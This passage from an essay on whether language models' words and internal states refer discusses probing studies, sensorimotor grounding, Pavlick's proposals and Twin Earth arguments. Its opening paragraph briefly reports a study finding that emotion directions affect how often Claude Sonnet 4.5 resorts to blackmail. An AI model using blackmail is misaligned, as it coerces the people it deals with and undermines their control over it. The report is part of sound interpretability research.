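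A 2026 study of a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, combined probing with intervention, though it concerned emotions and not places. As Barenholtz describes it, the study found directions in the model's internal states that indicate which emotion a character in a story is feeling, even though the stories never name the emotion. Much of this can also be done with simple word vectors, which gave the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time on similar stories about twelve emotions, compared with 8% for guessing. But the 2026 study also found that the emotion directions influence Claude's behaviour, including how often it resorts to blackmail. This is much better evidence about what the model does with the information, because word vectors have no behaviour to influence.

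### What text leaves out

Text says a lot about where cities are, but perhaps less about how a rose smells or how it feels to kick a ball. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, using ratings of about 4,442 words from earlier surveys of thousands of people. Seven of the survey questions were about general features, such as how pleasant something is or how easy it is to imagine. Six asked how much people experience what a word describes through a particular sense, and five asked how much they experience it by moving a part of the body, such as the hands or feet.

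The researchers gave the same questions to four models. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also trained on images. For each question, Xu and colleagues compared how well a model agreed with individual people and how well people agreed with one another. These are the numbers of questions on which they found no evidence that the model agreed less well:

| Model | General features (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
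|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, text only | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM, text only | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4, text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini, text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the features most closely related to vision, which suggests that training on images helped. But the two models differ in many other ways, and Gemini, which was also trained on images, failed every question about the senses.

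Xu and colleagues conclude that language alone gives an impoverished representation of sensory and motor features. But they asked models for ratings and did not use probes, so their method can't show that the information is missing from the models' internal states. A model might have the information but use the rating scale badly. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* mentions a later study in which training models on some of the human ratings substantially improved their predictions of the rest, so a small amount of help from people made much more of what the models had learned from text usable.

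Even if text-trained models do represent smells badly, their word "rose" may still refer to roses. Someone born without a sense of smell can talk about roses, though they might give unusual answers when asked how much people experience them by smelling. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born with little or no sight represent colours much as sighted people do. Their own results matter more to someone who thinks, like Harnad, that a word's meaning depends partly on its connection with the senses.

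### Pavlick's proposal

Ellie Pavlick, who co-wrote both of the colour studies, thinks research on internal structure should decide what models understand. In *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023), she argues that a model's successes and failures tell us little until we know how it produced them. It could succeed by a shortcut, or fail for reasons unrelated to meaning. Philosophers and cognitive scientists also disagree about whether meaning requires perception or communicative intentions, so Pavlick thinks we can't dismiss language models just because they lack both. In 2023 she thought it was still "anybody's game" whether they could be models of human understanding.

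Pavlick proposes comparing the concepts of a text-trained model with those of a system that has also had perceptual experience. If we could pair up their concepts in a way that preserves all the relations among them, each system could do any reasoning the other could and get the corresponding result. Pavlick thinks the two sets of concepts might then as well be the same. If we found differences, we could collect new data from people to see which system resembles them more.

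This seems a good way to find out whether text-trained models have the same conceptual roles as people, but the results can be hard to interpret. In the 2021 study, colour words matched colours imperfectly, partly because words like "orange" and "violet" have other meanings. Pavlick counts this in the models' favour, since a word's conceptual role should include more than what people see. She may be right, but if close and poor matches can both support the same conclusion, researchers need to predict in advance which words will match poorly. Abdou and colleagues found that colour words that often occur in fixed phrases tend to match less well, which could serve as such a prediction.

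A fair comparison is also hard to build. Pavlick and her colleagues trained one model on text alone and another on the same text with perceptual information. They had to use cooking videos to keep the text the same for both. They found no measurable difference between the models, but Pavlick doesn't rely on this result because the team might have combined the text and videos badly.

### Twin models

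If externalists are right about Twin Earth, even a perfect comparison of internal structure wouldn't determine what a model's words refer to, and neither would any other experiment on its internal states. Two models trained on identical text from Earth and Twin Earth could have the same weights, so the same probe or intervention, used with the same text, would give the same result on both. Yet their word "water" would refer to different liquids, if it referred to anything.

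The argument also applies to places. Suppose Twin Earth has a city called "Madrid" at the same latitude as ours. A probe that reads a latitude of 40 degrees from Earth's model will read the same latitude from Twin Earth's. Researchers on Earth would take this to be the latitude of our Madrid, but only because they trained the probe with coordinates from Earth. Researchers on Twin Earth could train an identical probe with their own coordinates and take it to be about their city.

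An internalist could reply that "water" has the same meaning on both planets. Internal structure might then determine what the models' words mean, but for someone like Baggio or Murphy this meaning wouldn't be a relation between a word and a liquid. Two planets would surely never produce identical text, but the argument only needs this to be possible, and short texts written before anyone knew chemistry could easily match.

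The argument isn't a reason to think models are worse at referring than people. If Luke had an exact double on Twin Earth, no brain scan could show which of them was talking about our Peano. We'd have to find out where each had learned the name.

Pavlick also gives an externalist defence of language models, which conflicts with the idea that internal structure should decide whether a model's words refer. She mentions her grandmother, Jean Pavlick, whom almost none of her readers have met. Having read the name, they can use it to refer to her, because Pavlick knows her and has passed the name on. Pavlick suggests that a language model can inherit reference in the same way. Her readers know almost nothing about Jean Pavlick. If they can still refer to her, researchers don't need to find a detailed representation of Madrid inside a model before accepting that its word "Madrid" refers to Madrid.

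Middle-earth is the opposite case. Its place names are related in ways that match a map, and a probe could perhaps read the positions of Mordor and the Shire from the internal states of a model trained on Tolkien's books. The model could also pass tests of consistency and intervention. But there is no Mordor for the word to refer to, except perhaps a fictional one. So detailed structure isn't enough for a word to refer to a real place, and the readers of Pavlick's article show that it isn't necessary either.

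### What the experiments can still tell us

Internal structure matters much more for whether a model's *states* refer. Coelho Mollo and Millière require a state to carry information about something in the world and to have the function of carrying it. The probes provide good evidence that some states meet the first condition, and the explanation from word counts supports this. Names of nearby cities occur together because people travel and trade between them, so a state that gets its information about Madrid from word counts gets it indirectly from Madrid.

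Simple word vectors also carry information about Madrid's location, yet few people would say that a table of word counts represents the city. A language model might differ by using the information. If editing one of the model's internal states changes its answers about distances, directions and sunsets, the model is using that state to keep track of where Madrid is, or at least of where people say it is. To decide between the two, we would have to know why training preserved the state, and no experiment on the finished model can establish that on its own.

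Experiments could also bear on whether a model has the intentions that some theories of reference require. Hattiangadi and Schoubye treat an implicit intention as a state that has the right content and explains why the speaker used a word. Interventions can test whether a state in the model explains its use of a word. Kripke's condition is that a speaker must keep using a name for the person they learned it for, and his example of an aardvark called Napoleon suggests an experiment. Researchers could run a probe for the year of death on the name "Napoleon" in an ordinary conversation about French history, where it should read about 1821. Then they could run it after a user has said that Napoleon is her pet aardvark. If the reading disappeared and then came back when the user asked about Waterloo, the model would be keeping track of which Napoleon the conversation was about.

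That would be evidence of something like what Kripke's condition requires, because a speaker who intends to keep using a name for the emperor has to distinguish him from the aardvark. It would not show that the model intends anything, since an address book with two entries for "Napoleon" also separates them without intending anything. A further test would be to change the state from the aardvark to the emperor and check whether the model stopped giving advice suited to an aardvark, such as recommending termites.
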